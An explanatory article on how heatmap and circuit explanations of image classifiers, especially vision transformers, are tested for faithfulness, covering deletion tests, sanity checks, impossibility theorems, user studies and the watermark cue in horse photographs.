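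The headline results also come from a CNN, where certified circuits reached 95% accuracy on their own class, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits, and were about half the size. On ViT-B/16, the best accuracies of the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two percentage points. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that fool classifiers, the CNN's certified circuits scored 94% and the full network scored 7%. Most of that gap probably arises because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, while the full network has no advance information about the class.

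A stable circuit isn't necessarily faithful, because if the underlying method makes the same mistake on every sample, the certificate will cover that mistake too. For ViT-B/16, the candidate components were the 768 output coordinates of each MLP, which may not be meaningful units.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that use neural network verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous range of inputs, or over a range of values patched into the rest of the network. Anani and colleagues' method does not provide this guarantee about what the circuit computes. According to Anani and colleagues, however, the algorithms' need for exact verification restricts them to small models and simple datasets such as handwritten digits and traffic signs.

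## How heatmaps are tested

A heatmap only gives each patch a score, so researchers can't run it by itself, as they can a circuit, to see whether it gives the full model's answer. Instead, they derive a prediction from the scores and check whether it holds. If a heatmap is faithful, removing its brightest patches should change the output more than removing other patches, and replacing the model's weights with random ones should change the map. Other tests check whether the bright area lies on the object and whether the map stays almost the same after small changes to the image. A map can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

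### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes patches in order of their scores, highest first, and records the probability of the predicted class $c$ along the way. With $x_{\setminus f}$ for the image without its top-scoring fraction $f$, the result is the area under the curve:

$$\text{Del} = \int_0^1 P(c \mid x_{\setminus f})\,df .$$

In a deletion test, a lower area under the curve is better. An insertion test starts with an empty image and adds patches in the same order, so a higher area is better.

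The toy model has two patches, so its deletion curve has three points. A map of direct contributions ranks the face first, and an attention map ranks the sky first. If removing a patch means blocking all attention to it, the probability of "cat" goes from 69% to 50% and stays there when the face goes first. When the sky goes first, it rises from 69% to 94% before falling to 50%. Joining the points with straight lines gives

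$$\text{Del}_{\text{face first}} = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{0.69+0.50}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{0.50+0.50}{2} = 0.55,$$

$$\text{Del}_{\text{sky first}} = \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{0.69+0.94}{2} + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{0.94+0.50}{2} = 0.77 .$$

The contribution map does better. The test uses only how a map ranks the patches, so a map that scored the face 0.51 and the sky 0.49 would do as well as one that scored them 0.99 and 0.01.

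Inserting the most important patches first produces the same images as deleting the least important first, but in reverse order. In the toy model, the face-first order therefore scores 0.77 on insertion and the sky-first order scores 0.55. With more patches, the two tests can disagree. If two patches each contain enough evidence for "cat", deleting one changes little, but inserting one is enough to restore the answer.

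In the breast MRI study, Poolpol and colleagues found such a disagreement for HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of an average gradient. HiResCAM and Grad-SAM, which weights attention by gradients, had almost the same deletion score (0.417 and 0.412), but HiResCAM had a clearly better insertion score (0.583 against 0.525).

Areas from different networks are not directly comparable. Suppose the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1 in one network and from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.1 in another. The areas are 0.5 and 0.3, although both networks lose half of their range at each step. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* therefore rescales each average curve by its own minimum and maximum before computing the area, which gives 0.5 for both networks in this example.

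### What replaces a deleted patch

Because a photograph can't have an empty patch, most tests remove a patch by painting it black or grey or by blurring it. A ViT trained on intact photographs has had few if any training images with half their patches painted over, so its confidence may drop because of the painted squares and their edges rather than the missing evidence. A black patch is also still a token with a key and a value, so [CLS] can attend to it.

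Blocking attention to the patch avoids these artefacts but has side effects of its own, because the model always received a full grid during training and the attention weights on the remaining tokens must rise to add up to 1.

In the toy model, the replacement can reverse the ranking of two heatmaps. Suppose a painted patch keeps the attention weight of the patch it covers but has its own value vector.

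| What replaces a removed patch | Deletion score, face first | Deletion score, sky first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, attention blocked | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Paint with the value vector (0, 0) | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Paint with the value vector (0, 2) | 0.41 | 0.39 |

In the last row, the paint happens to count as evidence for "dog", so painting over the sky adds 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 to the dog logit. The attention map gets the better score because it highlights a patch where the paint has a large effect.

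#### Wafer maps

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (May 2026) found a similar reversal in trained networks. The networks classified defect patterns on semiconductor wafers from 64 by 64 grids of working and defective chips. The study used rollout for a small ViT and Grad-CAM for the other three networks, and deleted pixels by setting them to zero or blurring them. The table gives the deletion scores for 198 wafers, with ranks in brackets.

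| Network and heatmap | Set to zero | Blurred |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.221 (1st) | 0.693 (3rd) |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 (2nd) | 0.700 (4th) |
| ResNet18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 (3rd) | 0.559 (1st) |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 (4th) | 0.681 (2nd) |

Rollout on the ViT fell from first place to third. The study's explanation is that zero means "background" on a wafer map, so setting a pixel to zero erases the chip, while blurring a compact cluster of defects leaves part of it visible. Zero is a sensible choice for this dataset, but a black square in an ordinary photograph doesn't mean "background".

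The study also deleted pixels in random order, which helps separate a heatmap's quality from the network's behaviour. With pixels set to zero, random order scored 0.480 for the ViT, so rollout was much better than chance. For the two CNNs, random order scored 0.498 and 0.508, about the same as Grad-CAM.

On the same ViT, last-layer attention scored 0.367 and Grad-CAM 0.492, no better than random order. The Grad-CAM result may depend on the choice of layer. The study's example Grad-CAM map for the ViT is blank, as happens when the map is computed from patch tokens that the classifier no longer uses. In the MRI study, by contrast, Grad-CAM had a deletion score of 0.336 and rollout 0.413.

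RISE had the best deletion scores on the wafers, between 0.09 and 0.13 for all four networks. It covers an image with thousands of random masks and averages them, weighting each mask by the probability the network gives the class when that mask is applied. RISE probably benefited from hiding pixels the same way the deletion test does, by setting them to zero. But on photographs of industrial products, it did worse than Grad-CAM for the three networks other than the ViT.

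#### Breast MRI scans

Poolpol and colleagues used 116 test scans to compare four ways of removing patches. The first two replaced patches with black or white, using values far outside the range of brightness in the data. The third used the darkest value in each scan, and the fourth blocked attention. The table gives the deletion scores for three of their class-specific methods. Gradient attention rollout is rollout with attention weighted by gradients of the class score.

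| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When patches were blacked out, hardly any method differed from random order, probably because the black patches disturbed the model whichever patches they replaced. Blocking attention separated the methods most clearly, and Poolpol and colleagues consider it the most principled option.

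They conclude that the ranking depends strongly on the replacement, but their figures mainly show an effect on how far the best methods beat random order. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout came first and second, or tied for first, under all four replacements, and the gaps between them were within the margin of error. The two methods' lead over random order grew from about 0.01 with black patches to 0.18 with blocked attention.

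Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to retrain the network on images without the highlighted pixels, as Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019. Several heatmap methods then did little better than a random ranking of the pixels. Retraining removes the mismatch between training and test images, but the new network can learn to use the remaining evidence, so the result is no longer about the model the heatmap was meant to explain.

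### Correlation with the effect of removal

Faithfulness correlation uses the size of the scores as well as their order. It selects random sets of pixels $S$, replaces each set with a baseline value, and correlates the total score of the set with the drop in the model's output $f_c$:

$$\text{FC} = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{i\in S} M_i,\ \ f_c(x)-f_c(x_{S\to\text{baseline}})\Big).$$

A perfect map would score 1 and an uninformative one about 0. The formula adds up the scores in each set, so it assumes that patches have independent effects, which is false when two patches contain the same evidence. The test also shares the problem of choosing what to replace removed patches with.

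In the toy model, AttnLRP correctly gave the sky a negative score. Some evaluations take the absolute values of scores first, so they would count this as an error.

### Overlap with the object

The pointing game takes the brightest pixel of a heatmap and checks whether it lies on the object, or inside a rectangle around it. The score is the share of images in which it does. The rest of the map doesn't affect the score. Large rectangles also make the test easy. If the rectangles cover an average of 59% of each image, a randomly placed point will be inside one 59% of the time.

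The energy-based pointing game uses the whole map. With non-negative scores $M_i$,

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i\in\text{object}}M_i}{\sum_i M_i} .$$

A map with the same value everywhere scores the share of the image that the object covers.

Like the overlap with hand-drawn outlines, both scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful heatmap will mark the water and score lower than an unfaithful one that marks the boat. A score of 0.6 for energy inside the object could mean that 40% of the map is wrong or that the model uses the background.

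*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* compares four combinations of network and heatmap on photographs of industrial products in which people had outlined the defects. Rollout on a small ViT had the highest overlap with the outlines (0.244) but the worst deletion score (0.770). Grad-CAM on a ResNet18 had an overlap of only 0.133 but the best deletion score (0.413). The heatmaps came from different networks, each trained once, so the comparison doesn't explain the difference, but it does show that the heatmap with the best overlap can have the worst deletion score.

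On the MRI scans, all the class-specific methods marked the lesion in a malignant example, although their deletion scores differed considerably. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout had almost the same deletion scores but produced noticeably different maps for a scan without a lesion.

### Stability under small changes

If two images look almost identical and the model gives them the same answer, one might expect almost identical explanations. Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in the heatmap when the input changes by a small amount $\delta$:

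$$\text{MS} = \max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\big\|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\big\| .$$

A lower score is better. In practice, the software tries a few random changes and keeps the largest score. The wafer study instead rotated and shifted the images slightly, added noise, and measured the cosine similarity between the heatmaps, where 1 means they have the same pattern.

This kind of test assumes that if a model gives similar answers to similar inputs, it also reasons similarly about them. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, list this among the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind work on faithfulness. The assumption may be false near a decision boundary, where a small change to the input can shift the model from one piece of evidence to another, and a faithful heatmap should then change too.

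A stable map can also be useless. For example, a map that always marks the centre of the image has a max-sensitivity of zero. In the wafer study, Grad-CAM on the ResNet18 put almost the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect, and had an average similarity of 0.834. Rollout on the ViT produced bright spots that moved with the input and had an average similarity of 0.845.

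#### A reproduction of "faithful" ViTs

Hu and colleagues made stability part of the definition of faithfulness in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2024). They call a ViT faithful if, for every image $x'$ within a fixed distance of $x$, the predicted probabilities stay close and the $k$ most important positions mostly stay the same:

$$\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k} \ge \beta .$$

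$T_k$ is the set of the top $k$ positions. If 8 of the top 10 remain, the overlap is 0.8. To keep the overlap high, the method adds noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into images) and passes the result to the ViT.

Kurek and colleagues argue that this definition describes robustness rather than faithfulness, and would call the result a robust ViT. The two conditions don't require the important positions to be the ones the prediction depends on. They also found a counterexample to one of the original theorems and had to revise the theorem.

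They then repeated the experiments while an attacker changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range to disturb the model and its heatmaps, and measured how much the heatmaps still overlapped with object outlines.

| Heatmap | Hu and colleagues | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Rollout | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| LRP | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 0.62 | 0.52 |
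| The same method with noise removal | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Adding and removing noise improved the last method in both studies, so the main result held. But the reproduction did not show the original's steady improvement from one method to the next. LRP beat rollout by four points in the original study but was twelve points behind it in the reproduction. The cause of the difference is unclear, because Kurek and colleagues used an outdated version of the code after the authors did not supply the current one. Their figures were closer to those Chefer and colleagues had published for images without an attack.

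The reproduction also included a deletion test on 4,000 ImageNet images, and both the ranking of the methods and the general trends matched the original. Removing the noise made some heatmap methods take more than ten times as long to run.

### Replacing the model's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed testing heatmaps by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers. If a heatmap explains what the network has learned, it should change when the weights are replaced. The test requires no deleted pixels or object outlines. In the cascading version, they randomised the output layer first and then each earlier layer in turn, until the whole network was random. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others. They compared each new map with the original by rank correlation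 and measures of visual similarity.

A second test compared a network trained on the correct labels with one trained on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The second network can't have learned any general relationship between pictures and classes, so its heatmaps should look different from the first network's.

The experiments used CNNs, including Inception v3 on ImageNet, and a small fully connected network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed when the weights did. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, an algorithm that finds outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

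Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. In their maps of a bird, the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero when signs were included. Both methods multiply by the pixels, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are meaningless, and a viewer could not have told from the map that the model had lost what it had learned.

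#### Whether the result depends on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the images in these tests make similar maps likely. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. A good heatmap would then show the digit for both networks, and the similarity would come from the task rather than from a fault in the heatmap method.

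Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. For one task, they split ten ImageNet classes into two groups of five, then shrank photographs and paired one from each group. The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, so in a picture of an espresso and a baboon, only the espresso mattered. A CNN trained on this task reached 77% accuracy. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network but both photographs for one with random weights, so it passed the test comparing trained and random networks, which it had previously failed. The plain gradient also passed.

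Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they argue that passing the test is too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones, and that failing on one task is not enough to reject a method. The designer of the paired images knows which half determines the label, so a heatmap's overlap with that half is better evidence of faithfulness than its overlap with an object in an ordinary photograph.

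#### What the test would mean for a ViT

The 2018 results do not carry over directly to ViTs. Guided backpropagation was designed for an activation function that sets negative values to zero, and ViTs use GELU. For other methods, the formulas partly determine the outcome. The cascading test randomises the class matrix first. Attention maps and rollout don't use this matrix, so both would stay the same while the model's predictions became random. Randomising block 12 next would change the last-layer attention map completely but only one of the twelve matrices in the rollout product. Gradient maps and maps of direct contributions would change at the first step because they start from a row of the class matrix.

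A method that fails the first step isn't class-specific, which is already clear from its formula. Randomising the attention layers is more informative because it tests whether a map reflects learned attention or only the architecture's layout.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Most studies test a few heatmap methods on one kind of network. For example, *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) covers gradient and attention methods on ViTs but has no CNN for comparison, according to the overview in *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar and colleagues, preprint, August 2026). Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 images from ImageNet-S. They used six gradient methods, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, rollout, AttnLRP, and three methods that hide parts of the image. Rollout and AttnLRP ran only on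 ViT-B/16, the one plain ViT in the group.

The table compares ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50, the only CNN included. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for copies of the image with some regions hidden.

| Method | Pointing game, ViT / ResNet | Energy on the object, ViT / ResNet | Max-sensitivity, ViT / ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point or even map | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.18 / 0.18 | – |
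| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.82 | 0.30 / 0.44 | 2.69 / 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.40 / 0.46 | 0.70 / 0.24 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 / 0.98 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 1.94 / 0.27 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 / 0.97 | 0.44 / 0.51 | 17.18 / 0.19 |
| Rollout | 0.64 / – | – | 0.09 / – |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 / – | – | 0.93 / – |
| RISE | 0.73 / 0.82 | – | 0.19 / 0.33 |
| LIME | 0.87 / 0.94 | – | 1.68 / 1.31 |

The pointing game tests whether a heatmap's brightest pixel falls inside the object's rectangle. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM passes in 93% of images, but only 56% of its energy lies on the object itself. That is still three times the share an even map would have, and the highest among the six methods with an energy score on this network. On Swin, a ViT variant with local attention, Grad-CAM scored 100% in the pointing game and 51% for energy.

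Rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16 and one of the worst at locating the object. It scored 0.64 in the pointing game, barely above the 0.61 for a random point. Nishankar and colleagues describe its maps as nearly flat, which would explain both results, since a nearly flat map has little that can change. This flatness also fits the finding that multiplying many attention matrices makes rollout maps more alike.

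#### Why Grad-CAM++ fails on ViT-B/16

Grad-CAM++ gives each location its own weight, a ratio of second and third derivatives of the class score. The formula assumes a network that averages its feature maps, as ResNet-50 does. In a ViT with global attention, terms of opposite sign can bring the denominator close to zero, which makes the weights extremely large. On 100 images, the median sensitivity was 2.0, but one image reached 523, and the method produced no usable map for 12 of the images. On Swin, where attention is local, Grad-CAM++ was as stable as Grad-CAM.

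#### Rankings on different networks

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing game score on each network and compared the rankings for every pair of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), where identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. A method's rank on one network therefore only weakly predicts its rank on another.

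Some rankings from CNNs may still be useful for plain ViTs, despite the low average. The correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.48, or 0.73 without Grad-CAM++. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because eight of the eleven methods that ran on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92, leaving only small differences to rank. The pointing game measures plausibility, so the result doesn't show whether faithfulness carries over from one network to another.

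#### Why the faithfulness scores are uninformative

The benchmark included faithfulness correlation, but all the average scores were between −0.072 and 0.085, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods ($p = 0.57$). The settings probably explain much of this. Each run changed 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels at random, an average of about one pixel per patch for a ViT-B/16, so every run disturbed the image in much the same way.

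The benchmark also used only 20 runs per image. The correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, and the scores for single images varied by 0.22 to 0.25. The benchmark also took absolute values of all heatmaps, which penalises methods that correctly identify evidence against a class. The near-zero scores are therefore not evidence that all the methods are unfaithful. Nishankar and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to this configuration.

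A second measure, the faithfulness estimate, removes 448 pixels at a time and again compares the heatmap's scores with changes in the output. On ViT-B/16, the highest values were 0.089 for RISE and 0.079 for a method that slides a patch over the image, and the lowest was −0.120 for rollout. Across all the networks, the differences between methods were not quite statistically significant after correction for testing five measures ($p = 0.055$).

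#### How far to trust the figures

The results come from a single random seed and one set of options for each measure. The networks differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Implementation also affects the results. When Nishankar and colleagues recomputed Grad-CAM's stability on ViT-B/16 with different code on 100 images, the average sensitivity was 0.27 instead of 1.94. At 0.27, Grad-CAM is about as stable on the ViT as on the ResNet, but at 1.94 it is far less stable.

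Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile with the description of the experiment. Averaging over 1,000 images should reduce the noise in faithfulness correlation to about 0.007, but the averages vary by several times that amount. For three networks, all 33 pointing game scores are multiples of 0.02, as they would be if the test had used 50 images. The table of running times lists SmoothGrad as faster than a single gradient, although it averages many gradients. Nishankar and colleagues have promised to release the individual results, which should settle these points. Until then, large gaps, such as the one between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16, are more reliable than differences of a few hundredths.

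## What a heatmap leaves out

If a heatmap method scores patches, its map for ViT-B/16 has at most 196 independent numbers, one for each patch. Even if every number is right, the map doesn't show which property of a patch the model used, how it combined the patches, or what change to the photograph would alter the answer. Eshghi and colleagues, who review 57 papers on one family of heatmap methods, write that a heatmap is not a complete explanation of a network.

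The heatmap of the Northern Flicker, for example, marked the bird's head without showing whether colour or shape decided the prediction. Higher resolution may not help, because both properties can occupy the same pixels. Altering the photograph can help show which property the classifier uses. A classifier that recognises tigers by their orange fur would fail on a black-and-white copy, but one that recognises them by their stripes would not.

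### Three rules with the same map

The way a model combines patches can also be invisible. Suppose a cat classifier uses two patches, one with ears and one with whiskers. Let $a$ be 1 if the ears are visible and 0 if something covers them, and let $b$ do the same for the whiskers. Three possible rules for the cat logit are

$$f_{\text{both}} = 4ab, \qquad f_{\text{sum}} = 2a+2b, \qquad f_{\text{either}} = 4(a+b-ab).$$

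The first rule requires both patches, the second adds their contributions, and the third requires only one patch. All three give a logit of 4 for the full photograph and 0 when both patches are covered.

Integrated Gradients, with the covered image as its baseline, averages the derivative with respect to $a$ along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). That derivative rises from 0 to 4 under the first rule, stays at 2 under the second and falls from 4 to 0 under the third. The average is 2 under all three rules, and it is also 2 for $b$. Shapley values also assign 2 to each input under every rule.

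| Rule | Integrated Gradients (ears, whiskers) | Shapley values | Plain gradient | Logit with the ears covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 0 |
| Adds them | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| Needs either | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 4 |

The plain gradient does differ between the first two rules, but plotting software usually rescales each map to its own range, so the two maps look alike again. Under the third rule, the gradient map is blank even though the model depends on the two patches.

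A ViT can implement any of these rules. The [CLS] token sums the patches' contributions, and an MLP can then respond only when the sum exceeds a high threshold, in proportion to the sum, or at full strength once a single patch has contributed.

Covering the patches separately and together reveals the rule. The interaction between them is

$$f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0),$$

which is 4 for the first rule, 0 for the second and −4 for the third. A heatmap has no place for this number because it belongs to a pair of patches. ViT-B/16 has 19,110 such pairs, and the model may also combine three or more patches at once.

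### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output over a baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X).$$

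It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for the baseline, which may be far from the photograph. Suppose two models each take a single feature, $t$, which is 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. The first computes $f(t)=t$. The second's output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.2 at $t=0.8$ and then falls with a slope of −1, so it also reaches 1 at $t=1$. The feature scores 1 − 0 = 1 in both models, but increasing it slightly from its value in the photograph raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

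The central theorem extends this to any example and feature. For any score and any behaviour of the model near the example, some model has both. A person who sees only the score therefore cannot reliably tell two behaviours apart, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". If specificity is the worst-case probability of recognising the first behaviour and sensitivity is the same for the second, then

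$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which already reaches the limit.

The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighbourhood being asked about, and a class of possible models rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions. A black baseline image and an ordinary neural network usually meet these conditions. The theorem then applies to two common uses of attribution, deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and finding out whether the model responds to it at all.

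This is a worst-case result over many possible models. It doesn't prove that an Integrated Gradients map of a particular trained ViT is wrong, and training might favour models for which the scores are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility in small networks trained on five tabular datasets and in CNNs trained on three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did too on images.

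The image experiments tested single pixels, but people usually read a heatmap by region. Although the theorem extends to groups of features, the experiments do not show how often conclusions about regions fail in practice.

#### Methods and tasks outside the result

Plain gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes, because a derivative measures the effect of such changes. Most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. Attention maps and rollout are not complete in the sense the theorem requires, so it doesn't cover them, but this doesn't make them reliable.

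Running the model on altered inputs also avoids the problem. If the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, $n$ random tests of one feature can detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$ with

$$\text{specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five tests give a sensitivity of 92%. For a watermark of ten pixels that can all vary, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. A researcher who suspects a specific watermark can remove it, which takes one run per image.

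*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem arises in much simpler functions than these theorems require, because a single group of correlated features is enough to cause it. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the cat example, "ears and whiskers together" would correctly score 4 under all three rules, but that score still wouldn't identify the rule.

### Whether heatmaps help people predict a model

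A heatmap could still be useful to someone who looks at many examples and works out the model's rule. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps. One control group saw maps of visually striking regions, made without using the model.

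The first task used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. The second used two families of leaves that untrained people find hard to tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, and the model was wrong on half the images. The table gives participants' accuracy, combined over the rounds, relative to that of people who saw no heatmaps. A value of 1 means no benefit, and asterisks mark significant improvements.

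| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering regions in turn) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |

Grad-CAM helped most with the huskies, where participants only had to notice the snow or grass. After the last round, participants who had seen its maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the model's answers, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen no heatmaps. No method helped with the foxes. Deletion scores did not predict which methods would be useful.

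Colin and colleagues suggest that the fox maps failed because they show where the evidence is but not what it is. When a map highlights an ear, a viewer can't tell whether the model used its shape, width or colour. They found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only three tasks, which also differed in difficulty and in how often the model was wrong. The husky and fox models were CNNs, not vision transformers.

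### Whether heatmaps help people notice mistakes

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) studied a different use of explanations, deciding whether to trust a prediction. Its 19 studies, with 50 participants each, tested four explanation methods for CNN-based models. In one task, people saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

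In another task, people saw Grad-CAM maps for four possible classes, without the class names, and chose the one they thought was correct. When the model had classified the bird correctly, they chose the right class in 71.2% of cases. When the model was wrong, they chose the true class in 26.4% of cases, close to the 25% expected by chance. They identified the class the model had predicted more often, in 53.6% of these cases.

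The maps therefore contained some information about the model's choice but did little to help people recognise that it was wrong. The maps may still have been faithful, because a faithful map of a mistaken prediction marks the evidence that led to the mistake, and that evidence can look convincing.

Participants still valued explanations. On average, before switching to a model without them, they wanted 6.2% higher accuracy for low-risk uses and 10.9% higher accuracy for high-risk ones.

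*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for relying on fine-grained ratings, which people apply inconsistently, and for hiding parts of the explanations produced by prototype-based models. These objections apply less to the Grad-CAM task with four maps, where people made a single choice that the researchers could check.

Preference studies measure whether a heatmap is plausible to people, not whether it is faithful to the model. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), for example, 43 people named an object from a heatmap and the correspondingly masked photograph, then picked the clearest of several maps.

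### Looking for an unknown cue

People often make heatmaps to check whether a model relies on a spurious cue, one that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The models were a small CNN and a ResNet-50.

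When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, gradient maps highlighted it, but they also highlighted it for models that did not use it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On hand X-rays, plain gradients scored 0.65 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.56 for the normal one. On dog images, the normal model scored higher, 0.76 against 0.71. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

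An unknown cue is even harder to find if the images being examined don't contain it. A model that has learned to use a tag may rely on ordinary evidence in images without one, so even a perfect heatmap of such an image would not reveal the problem.

The researchers also asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some of them knew which cues to look for. The explanations included TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class prediction is to a concept the user defines with example images. The table gives median ratings, first for a normal model and then for one that relied on a spurious cue.

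| Explanation | Without prior warning | With prior warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |

SmoothGrad made people who hadn't been warned somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but their median rating was still neutral. Only people who used TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked when the cue was unknown.

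*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective even then, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. A good score would show that explanations of normal and faulty models differ detectably, but not that a person would notice and understand the difference.

### The copyright tag in the horse photographs

Heatmaps have revealed a previously unknown cue in a widely used dataset. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises an image by the statistics of its local features. Both recognised horses accurately. LRP maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider,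 but the map for the Fisher vector model was brightest in the lower left corner, on a small source tag.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the images came from Flickr, where horse pictures often carried these watermarks, and neither the competition's organisers nor its participants noticed them for years.

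The researchers then edited photographs to test whether the tag highlighted in the heatmap affected the prediction. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction but left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse".

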